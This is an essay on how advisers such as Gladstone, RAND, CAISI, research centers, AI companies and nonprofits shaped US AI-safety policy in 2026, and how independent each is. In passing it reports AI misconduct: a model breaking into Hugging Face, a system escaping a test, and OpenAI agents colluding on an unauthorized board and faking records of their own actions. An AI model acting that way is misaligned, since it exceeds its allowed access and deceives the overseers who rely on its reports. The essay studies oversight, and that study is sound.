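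Those members had other ways to learn about Chinese spying, including classified intelligence, and RAND had published its study on protecting model weights a year earlier. Gladstone has not named the offices it spoke to. If it met with the office of one of the four members, and an early draft of the bill changed after the meeting, the case that Gladstone influenced the bill would be fairly strong.

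### The reasons lawmakers gave in 2026

Lawmakers who supported AI safety legislation in 2026 mostly cited incidents involving AI systems. On September 15, ten House members of both parties asked their leaders to take up such bills immediately. They pointed to incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and complained that OpenAI had not known for about a week that its model had broken into Hugging Face (FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*). A month earlier, two House members had introduced a bill to monitor AI systems that do AI research. The announcement, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* (Office of Rep. Whitesides), also cites a system that escaped from a test.

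Outside experts affected the wording of the September letter. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* reports that the lawmakers relied on an August 26 review by two research organizations, Redwood Research and METR. The reviewers found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged messages on an unauthorized board, and that some had faked records of their own actions. The lawmakers used these findings within three weeks of their publication. Unlike most of Gladstone's evidence, the findings were public and concerned a single event at a named company.

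The reasons politicians give do not always show what influenced them. A public break-in is easier to cite than a private conversation, and an earlier briefing may have prepared some members to take the break-in seriously. If so, members whom a firm had briefed should have responded sooner or more strongly than similar members who had not been briefed. This cannot be checked because nobody has published a list of the briefed members.

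At the House roundtable of April 2026, Mark Beall, Gladstone's former chief executive, told lawmakers that the country could lose its competitive edge in AI if Congress did not act on national security concerns. According to the AP, members already had many worries. Several were troubled by Anthropic's recent disclosures about its Mythos model, and Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to set sensible limits. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told members, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but also wanted the government to fund safety research.

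Nobody seems to have recorded what the members thought before and after the session. Seven months later, a group of House members founded an AI safety caucus. Of the eight members whom the AP names at the roundtable, only Yassamin Ansari was among the founders, and the AP reports that she had asked about the war with Iran, energy use and the climate. The two groups came together for different purposes, so the small overlap is weak evidence about Beall's influence, though it does show that attending one event was neither necessary nor usually enough to make a member join the caucus.

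The congressional AI safety caucus began on November 19, 2026, with three co-chairs and 26 other founding members. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) noted that seven of the 26 were Republicans, which is striking given that the White House opposes regulation. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. Whitesides, 2026) gives the summer's incidents as the reason for founding it. The caucus plans to gather AI developers, technical experts and government officials to brief members and staff after serious incidents, and to connect congressional offices with outside experts.

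The caucus could give small advisory firms regular access to Congress. Its announcement does not name any advisers, explain how the caucus will choose them, or mention asking them to disclose their clients. The announcement shows that demand for briefings rose after the incidents, but not that briefings created the concern.

It is also hard to credit any one adviser with a bill's passage when many groups support it. Beall's current organization, the AI Policy Network, endorsed a bipartisan AI security bill in July 2026, as did the America First Policy Institute, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and Google (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026).

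So far, all this attention has produced few decisions. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by September 17, though their main sponsor hoped for a vote in December. A former Pentagon technology executive had told Harris and Harris that legislators would have "a significant appetite to shut this all down" if they knew how compromised one laboratory might be, meaning that they would want to move sensitive research out of insecure companies. In 2026 legislators learned of several real security failures, and most legislators did not go nearly that far. Their response suggests that alarming information influences legislators less than he thought, although the failures were not the Chinese spying he had in mind.

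### Gladstone's reports in government files

The State Department told The Washington Times that Gladstone's first report was one of many sources and that officials "may reference" it, which leaves open whether anyone had used it. The statement is not good evidence that officials ignored the report either, because departments often distance themselves from controversial studies.

Gladstone's second report also appeared on the website of Prince William County, Virginia. Prince William County's *Data Center Advisory Group* (2025) records that at a meeting on April 30, 2025, a member called Kathy K. shared what the minutes call an article, pointed out passages on cooling systems and equipment, and suggested posting it on the group's page. She was almost certainly the homeowners' roundtable representative named in Prince William County's *Team Charter* (2024). The minutes don't indicate that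 the county had asked for the report or was using it to plan data center security.

The group's job was to advise the county on the local effects of data centers, especially noise. The rest of that meeting covered sound measurements, a survey of residents and the timetable for a noise ordinance. The report does not appear in Prince William County's notes for May 7 or in its *Data Center Ordinance Advisory Group* (2025), which covers May 14. The county's supervisors had disbanded the group by October 10, according to the headline of Edington's *'A gut punch:' Prince William supervisors disband resident-led data center advisory group* (2025).

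One resident noticed the report and passed it on. There is no sign that it affected the ordinance or that Gladstone had any contact with the county. Without the minutes, the file could have looked like evidence of influence on local government.

### Experiments on advice to officials

Nobody appears to have run an experiment on closed briefings about catastrophic AI risk. The closest evidence comes from studies of other kinds of advice, and their results differ depending on whether the outcome measured is attention, belief or decisions.

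Getting officials' attention depends partly on who is asking. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016), a political organization requested meetings with 191 congressional offices. When the request revealed that the attendees were donors, senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often. A small firm without donors has to interest an office in some other way.

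Schiff and Schiff (2023) emailed more than 7,300 American state legislators about AI for *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*. Some emails told a story, and others gave expert information. Both drew more engagement than a plain message, and the stories drew about as much as the expert information. This fits Zvi Mowshowitz's view that briefers need concrete scenarios. But the researchers measured things like clicks on links, which don't show whether legislators believed what they read.

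The best evidence on whether officials change their beliefs comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with officials from 2,150 municipalities. In one, mayors and other officials estimated how well early-childhood programs worked, then learned what studies had found and moved their estimates toward those findings. Many were willing to pay for the findings, and they valued larger studies more, which suggests they cared about the quality of the evidence.

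*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) found that policymakers at development workshops paid too little attention to how uncertain a result was. If officials treat AI forecasts the same way, they may remember the insiders' figure of 4 to 20 percent but forget that it came from a few people.

Officials' beliefs also change without any briefing. *Local US Officials' Views on the Impacts and Governance of AI*, by Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, surveyed local American officials in 2022 and again in 2023. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Republican officials moved to majority support for regulating AI. A firm that had briefed them during that time could easily have credited its briefing with the change. The surveys can't isolate ChatGPT's effect either, because so much else happened that year.

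To test whether briefings change decisions, Hjort and colleagues invited a random group of mayors to a short talk on reminder letters to taxpayers, a cheap and well-tested way to collect more tax. More than a year later, the researchers asked which municipalities were using such letters. Attending the talk had raised the chance that a municipality used them by about 10 percentage points, from a base of roughly 30%. About 40% of the invited mayors attended, so every 100 invitations led about four more municipalities to send letters.

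That is a large effect for one talk, but the conditions were close to ideal. A mayor could send the letters without anyone else's approval, they cost little, and earlier trials had shown that they worked. An official who hears that AI developers may lose control of their systems has no remedy of that kind. Most of what Gladstone recommended needed action by Congress, would have cost companies a great deal, and had never been tried.

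Legislators can respond to briefings as well. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) arranged for randomly chosen members of one state legislature to receive briefings on pending bills, and the briefings made them more likely to co-sponsor those bills. The bills were ordinary ones, though, and co-sponsoring an existing bill is a much smaller step than creating a regulator.

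Congressional staff are also an important audience because they often decide what their members read. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes 2019) surveyed 101 senior staff members and found that most misjudged what their constituents wanted. Those who relied more on business and conservative groups misjudged it more. These groups may have shaped what staff believed, but staff may also have chosen groups they already agreed with. Only about one in ten people contacted for the survey replied.

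Changing a national policy is harder than changing one person's mind. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues before the federal government and found that policy on most of them had not changed after four years, often despite heavy lobbying. By that standard, it is normal that Gladstone's plan was not adopted, and this does not show that the briefings were unpersuasive.

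A confident expert in a closed AI briefing may change officials' beliefs more than a study changed those of the Brazilian mayors, because officials who know little about a subject have weak prior beliefs and there may be no critic present to answer the expert. Their decisions are probably harder to change, because action on AI lacks what made the tax letters easy to adopt. Such a briefing will therefore most likely leave an official more worried but not doing much differently until an incident makes action possible. This is an inference from studies of other subjects, and a direct test could easily overturn it.

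### The records that would settle it

A researcher would first need a list of who attended Gladstone's briefings and when. She could then compare officials who attended with colleagues in similar jobs who did not. The comparison would still be imperfect, because officials already worried about AI are more likely to accept an invitation.

Slides and notes would show what the firm told people, and whether a phrase or proposal reached the government through it. For the State Department, the most useful documents would be drafts of the October 2022 tender and any memorandum on whether to add AI to the risks the bureau monitors. A memorandum that cited Gladstone and gave reasons that appeared nowhere else would be much better evidence than any resemblance between the plan and a later bill.

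Such records are hard to get, even for formal policy. The administration described the June 2026 framework to a few technology companies but did not publish the details, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain them (IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). In August, five Democratic senators had complained that the government's standards for judging models were opaque (Office of Sen. Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026)).

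Old documents show what officials believed before a briefing only if someone wrote it down at the time. For future briefings, an agency could measure the effect cheaply by randomly choosing half the officials on a waiting list to attend now and the rest three months later. It would ask everyone before the first session, and again just before the second, how likely they thought particular events were and what they would do about them. Comparing the two groups' answers would show how much the briefing had changed beliefs, and comparing their budgets and memoranda over those months might show whether it had also changed what they did. If the questions were about whether events would happen within a year or two, the agency could also learn whether the briefing had made its officials' forecasts more accurate.

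## Whether other advisers are more independent

An official who doubts a small firm's warning can take the same question to the government's own testers, a federally funded research center, a think tank, an AI company or a nonprofit. These advisers have interests too. The official can compare advisers by asking who pays them, what else they sell, what access they have to AI models, whether their staff hold security clearances, and what they disclose.

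One argument for government advisers is that a civil servant earns the same whether she finds a model dangerous or harmless, and she has no training course to sell. She may also be able to read intelligence that a private firm can't. But her superiors may want a particular answer if the administration is trying to promote the industry.

### Government reviews and outside testers

Representative Josh Gottheimer argued in November 2026 that private testers are useful to developers but have neither the capacity nor the clearances to take the government's place, MeriTalk reported. His bill would require National Security Agency (NSA) reviews of some models.

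Security clearances matter most for weaponization. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a chemical weapon, a tester may need to compare it with classified knowledge of how such weapons work. Clearances matter less for loss of control, because most of the evidence is in the developers' own logs and experiments. METR and Redwood Research, the two private groups that reviewed the Hugging Face break-in, mainly needed OpenAI's records. The government could also give clearances to more outside testers, as it already does for other contractors.

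Gottheimer's point about capacity also applies to the government. His bill would let a developer release its model if the NSA missed the review deadline, which suggests he thinks the agency might miss it.

### Federally funded research centers

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a possible compromise, since it works for the government but can usually pay specialists more than an agency can. The Federation of American Scientists published a proposal to use such centers under the June 2026 executive order on frontier AI. Under the order, the NSA helps write the classified cyber benchmarks and makes the final decision on which models meet them. The proposal would have the Defense Department use an FFRDC to do the testing.

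A developer that volunteered a model would give the center access to it. The center would test the model on isolated computers and report whether it exceeded each standard's threshold, fell short of it or could not be classified. The NSA's director would then decide. This division of labor comes from the federal program for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors test a service and agency officials accept or reject the risk. In that program, though, cloud companies usually hire and pay their own assessors.

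FFRDCs avoid that arrangement because each center's sponsoring agreement with an agency restricts its outside work. They also generally can't compete with private companies for federal contracts, so a center that recommended more AI training for officials could not bid against Gladstone to provide it. But its sponsor could assign it the work without a competition, so a center may also gain from finding that a problem needs more study.

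The Federation of American Scientists concludes that AI developers could not fund the centers that assess them. The Federal Acquisition Regulation has long been less strict, because it lets each agreement specify whether a center may take outside work and from whom. The restrictions also apply to the center and not necessarily to the institution that runs it. Carnegie Mellon University, for example, runs one of the four centers in the proposal and also employs Zico Kolter, who co-founded Gray Swan and sits on OpenAI's board.

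The centers are less independent of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors all four. The NSA itself sponsors one, a computing center at the Institute for Defense Analyses, so that center would be checking the work of the agency that funds it. The proposal concedes that FFRDCs are "not perfectly insulated" but argues that they would still be a significant improvement on having the NSA check its own benchmarks.

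The extra step would take time. The proposal predicts delays from coordination between agencies but doesn't estimate their length. If issuing the task and writing the report took 10 of the 30 days the order allows for government access, the center would have 20 left for testing.

The proposal's rough budget is $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. It assumes 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first and 38 to 58 staff-years of work. That is less than 1 percent of the staff-years that Congress allows the Defense Department to use at such centers. If $20 million a year pays for 15 evaluations and $50 million pays for 30, each evaluation costs about $1.3 million to $1.7 million, at least five times what the State Department paid Gladstone for its whole study.

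An FFRDC would also answer a narrower question than Gladstone did. Testing whether a model can break into computers wouldn't help a State Department bureau decide whether to take loss of control seriously. The bureau could instead have asked an FFRDC to review Gladstone's draft, which would have been much cheaper than testing models.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new FFRDC at the Commerce Department. The center would study how to evaluate models and would hire from the same pool of people as industry. It would not depend on the Defense Department, but nobody has created it.

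### CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) comes closest to the ideal of a public tester with nothing to sell. FedScoop reports that Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. Transformer puts its funding for the year at about $15 million, which includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, considers $15 million too little for the center's tasks. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to give the center $20 million a year, thinks it will eventually need about $100 million.

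CAISI doesn't appear to publish a headcount, but NIST, its parent institute, describes the center's teams as small. CAISI's British counterpart has more than three times as many staff. NIST requires the center's staff to be US citizens, and some of them presumably hold clearances, since the center's agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings.

That access is CAISI's main advantage over a firm like Gladstone, which had to rely on what insiders told it. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. CAISI already had relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers could see what a model could do if someone got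 around its refusals.

However, the developers cooperate voluntarily, and nobody has to act on the results. Transformer reports that CAISI tested Anthropic's Mythos days before the administration blocked access to it, but that the evaluation seems to have had little influence on the decision. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for three recent models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none from CAISI. CAISI may have found less, or it may have reported its findings privately.

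CAISI has no customers to please, but it does have to satisfy the White House. In April 2026 the administration removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Between the two departures, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the executive order (Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). They also had it take down the announcement of the May agreements.

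By November the center still wasn't publishing, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an earlier report that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result, but outsiders would struggle to detect a change because they can no longer read the results.

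The center had always chosen whether to publish. The Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing. The new order classifies more of the process. Tech Policy Press contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where regulators publish at least some of their criteria or leave records that courts and journalists can examine later.

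CAISI also relies on private companies for some of its methods. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a test of how risky models are in chemistry, through a partnership with the center (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). Scale sells data and testing services to AI developers, and Meta, which builds frontier models, bought 49 percent of it in 2025. An official who turns to CAISI to avoid commercial interests would want to know about these ties, though they don't show that DualChem is biased.

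### The dispute over RAND

Think tanks sell less than consultancies, but somebody still pays for their research. RAND has advised the government since the 1940s. In 2023, some of its employees raised concerns that it had become a vehicle for effective altruist ideas after taking money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation started by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Brendan Bordelon reported their concerns in Politico's *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023).

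The money came to about $15 million or $16 million that year, depending on the account. This was a small part of RAND's annual revenue of several hundred million dollars, but probably a large part of its AI spending.

The dispute became serious because RAND had helped with President Biden's executive order on AI. According to Politico, RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" drafts and were especially involved in Section 4, which introduced reporting requirements for developers. An AI researcher told Politico that by proposing key provisions itself, RAND had gone from technical assistance to an "influence operation". Liberty Nation, a partisan website, later quoted the remark.

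RAND's spokesperson said that it provided initial recommendations for some provisions of Biden's executive order, and that it exists to research important topics and share the results (DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023)). Even RAND's own account is much better evidence of influence than anything known about Gladstone. It doesn't show that Open Philanthropy chose the recommendations, since RAND's experts may have held those views before the grants.

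The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published a hostile letter to RAND from Ted Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican. Cruz pointed out that Biden's executive order included all six recommendations a RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee. But the official testified only six weeks before Biden signed the order, when drafting was probably well under way, so the overlap doesn't show which came first.

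Cruz also got some of RAND's connections wrong. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, but it was Moskovitz's foundation. He also wrote that RAND's president, Jason Matheny, was a member of the trust that oversees Anthropic, but Anthropic says Matheny left the trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

That same month, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee raised a different concern in a letter to NIST about its plans to fund outside research on AI safety. They asked how NIST would choose the recipients and complained that work in the field was often self-referential and had not faced enough criticism from other experts. The letter did not name RAND, but Politico reported that NIST intended to give RAND some of the money. This criticism was more useful than Cruz's because it could be valid even if no donor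 had influenced a researcher.

RAND also shows the limits of the FFRDC model. It runs several of these centers for the Defense and Homeland Security departments, but the restrictions on them did not stop other parts of RAND from taking Open Philanthropy's money. But the foundation listed its grants publicly, so reporters could trace them. Outsiders can't trace payments from any private customers Gladstone may have.

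### Briefings by AI companies

AI companies know the most about their own models and have the most obvious interest in what officials do about them. In March 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, met privately with members of the House Homeland Security Committee from both parties. Thomas (2026) writes that they discussed how rivals can copy advanced AI systems and how sensitive technology crosses borders. Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of using its Claude models to improve their own, and had used the accusation to argue for tighter limits on sharing technology abroad, so it was briefing lawmakers on an issue where it was already advocating a policy.

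Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon at the time for designating it a "supply chain risk", though the group apparently discussed this only briefly. Everyone in the room presumably knew that Clark worked for Anthropic, so they could allow for his interest more easily than for that of a consultant with secret clients. But knowing who employs him doesn't help a lawmaker check what he said.

The government sometimes pays for this kind of advice. The AI Now Institute quotes Pentagon contracts under which AI companies were to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", which means predicting the dangers their own future products might pose. The reason given in the contracts is that the companies have a clear view of the next generation of models.

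Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that trusting companies to report on their own risks was a conflict of interest and that the public needed independent assessments. She also doubted that the companies were fit to design the safeguards, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other companies' networks during tests.

Her objection is strongest when a company judges whether a risk is acceptable, and weaker when it reports what an unreleased model can do, because nobody else may know. Some of these reports also embarrass the company. OpenAI had little to gain commercially from disclosing that its models had attacked Hugging Face, so officials had more reason to believe the disclosure than an announcement that a model was safe.

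Independent evaluators could check such claims, but AI companies can limit their access or stop using them, as the Associated Press noted. Even an unpaid evaluator therefore has a reason to avoid offending the company that controls its access.

### The AI Policy Network

Nonprofits have no shareholders, and many sell nothing, but they need donors. The AI Policy Network, where Mark Beall is president of government affairs, campaigns for federal AI legislation. It doesn't appear to sell training or software, so Beall no longer has the most obvious conflict he had at Gladstone. He may have a new one, because a group that raises money to campaign against a danger would find it awkward to conclude that the danger is small.

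The network's donors do not appear to be public, and American nonprofits generally don't have to name theirs. There is also no sign that the network has special access to AI models. Beall worked at the Pentagon, so he probably once held a clearance, but whether he still does is not public. Officials know no more about the network on these points than they do about Gladstone, though the network is more open about wanting to change the law.

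### The advisers compared

| Adviser | Who pays | What else it sells | Access to models | Clearances | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms | Government for Gladstone, by its own account; often AI developers for testing firms | Training, software or testing | Ordinary customer access for Gladstone; developers give testing firms more | Not public | Some contracts and reports; rarely a full client list |
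| FFRDCs | Sponsoring agency | Little, because of limits on outside work | Would depend on developers volunteering | Yes, at the four proposed centers | Everything to the sponsor; little to the public if classified |
| CAISI | Congress | Nothing | Unreleased models, by voluntary agreement | Probably some staff | Assessments until June 2026, then none |
| Think tanks (RAND) | Agencies and foundations | Research, mostly for government | Varies by project | Many staff | Most unclassified reports and many funders |
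| AI companies (Anthropic) | Customers and investors | AI models, including to government | Full access to their own | Probably some staff | Safety documents, but not closed briefings |
| Nonprofits (AI Policy Network) | Donors, apparently unnamed | Nothing known | None known | Not public | Policy positions |

No adviser does well on all five questions. CAISI has the best combination of public funding and access, but it has stopped publishing. RAND discloses far more, but depends partly on donors with strong views about AI. Small firms and the AI Policy Network disclose the least, but that is easier to fix than an FFRDC's dependence on its sponsor or an AI company's financial interest in selling AI.

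### Whether mixing advisers helps

Since every adviser has some bias, an official might consult several and hope that their errors cancel out. This works only if they make different errors. Suppose she thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and asks three advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time. If they reached their views independently and all endorse the claim, she should be about 93 percent confident in it. If all three took their view from the same source, she has in effect asked one adviser and should be only 70 percent confident.

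Some advisers on AI risk share a funder. Fortune (2023) relayed a Politico report that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A congressional aide who checked a RAND recommendation with one of these fellows might have been consulting two sources with the same funder. The foundation, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is also the main funder of the publication Transformer, which disclosed this in its article on CAISI.

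Moskovitz also owned part of Anthropic. In 2025 he transferred the stake, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest (Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*). He can no longer profit from it personally, but the charity will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

People with a common funder can still think for themselves. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, told the Washington Examiner that he had complied with every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. But a foundation can make advice more uniform without pressuring anyone. If it mostly funds people who already think AI could be catastrophic, officials will hear that view more often than they would if they chose experts at random. Nobody appears to have measured how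 large this effect is in Washington.

Advisers can also share sources, which is harder to notice. Gladstone's executive summary cited four sources for its opening claim, and two of them were Jack Clark and his Anthropic colleague Dario Amodei. A House member who read that summary and then attended Clark's briefing could easily have thought that an independent firm had confirmed what Clark said. Someone who heard Beall when he was at Gladstone and again when he was at the AI Policy Network would have heard one person's opinion twice.

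Officials can learn more from advisers who disagree with each other. Robert Atkinson, the think-tank founder, doesn't fear extinction, so his support for safety research at the House roundtable was more informative to an official than another endorsement from someone who does.

Atkinson's think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, takes money from large technology companies, which have reasons to prefer light regulation. If one adviser puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent and another at zero, an official can't just average the two, because 10 percent is no better supported than either estimate. The official would learn more by asking both advisers how they reached their numbers, and by treating two advisers who rely on the same insider as one source.
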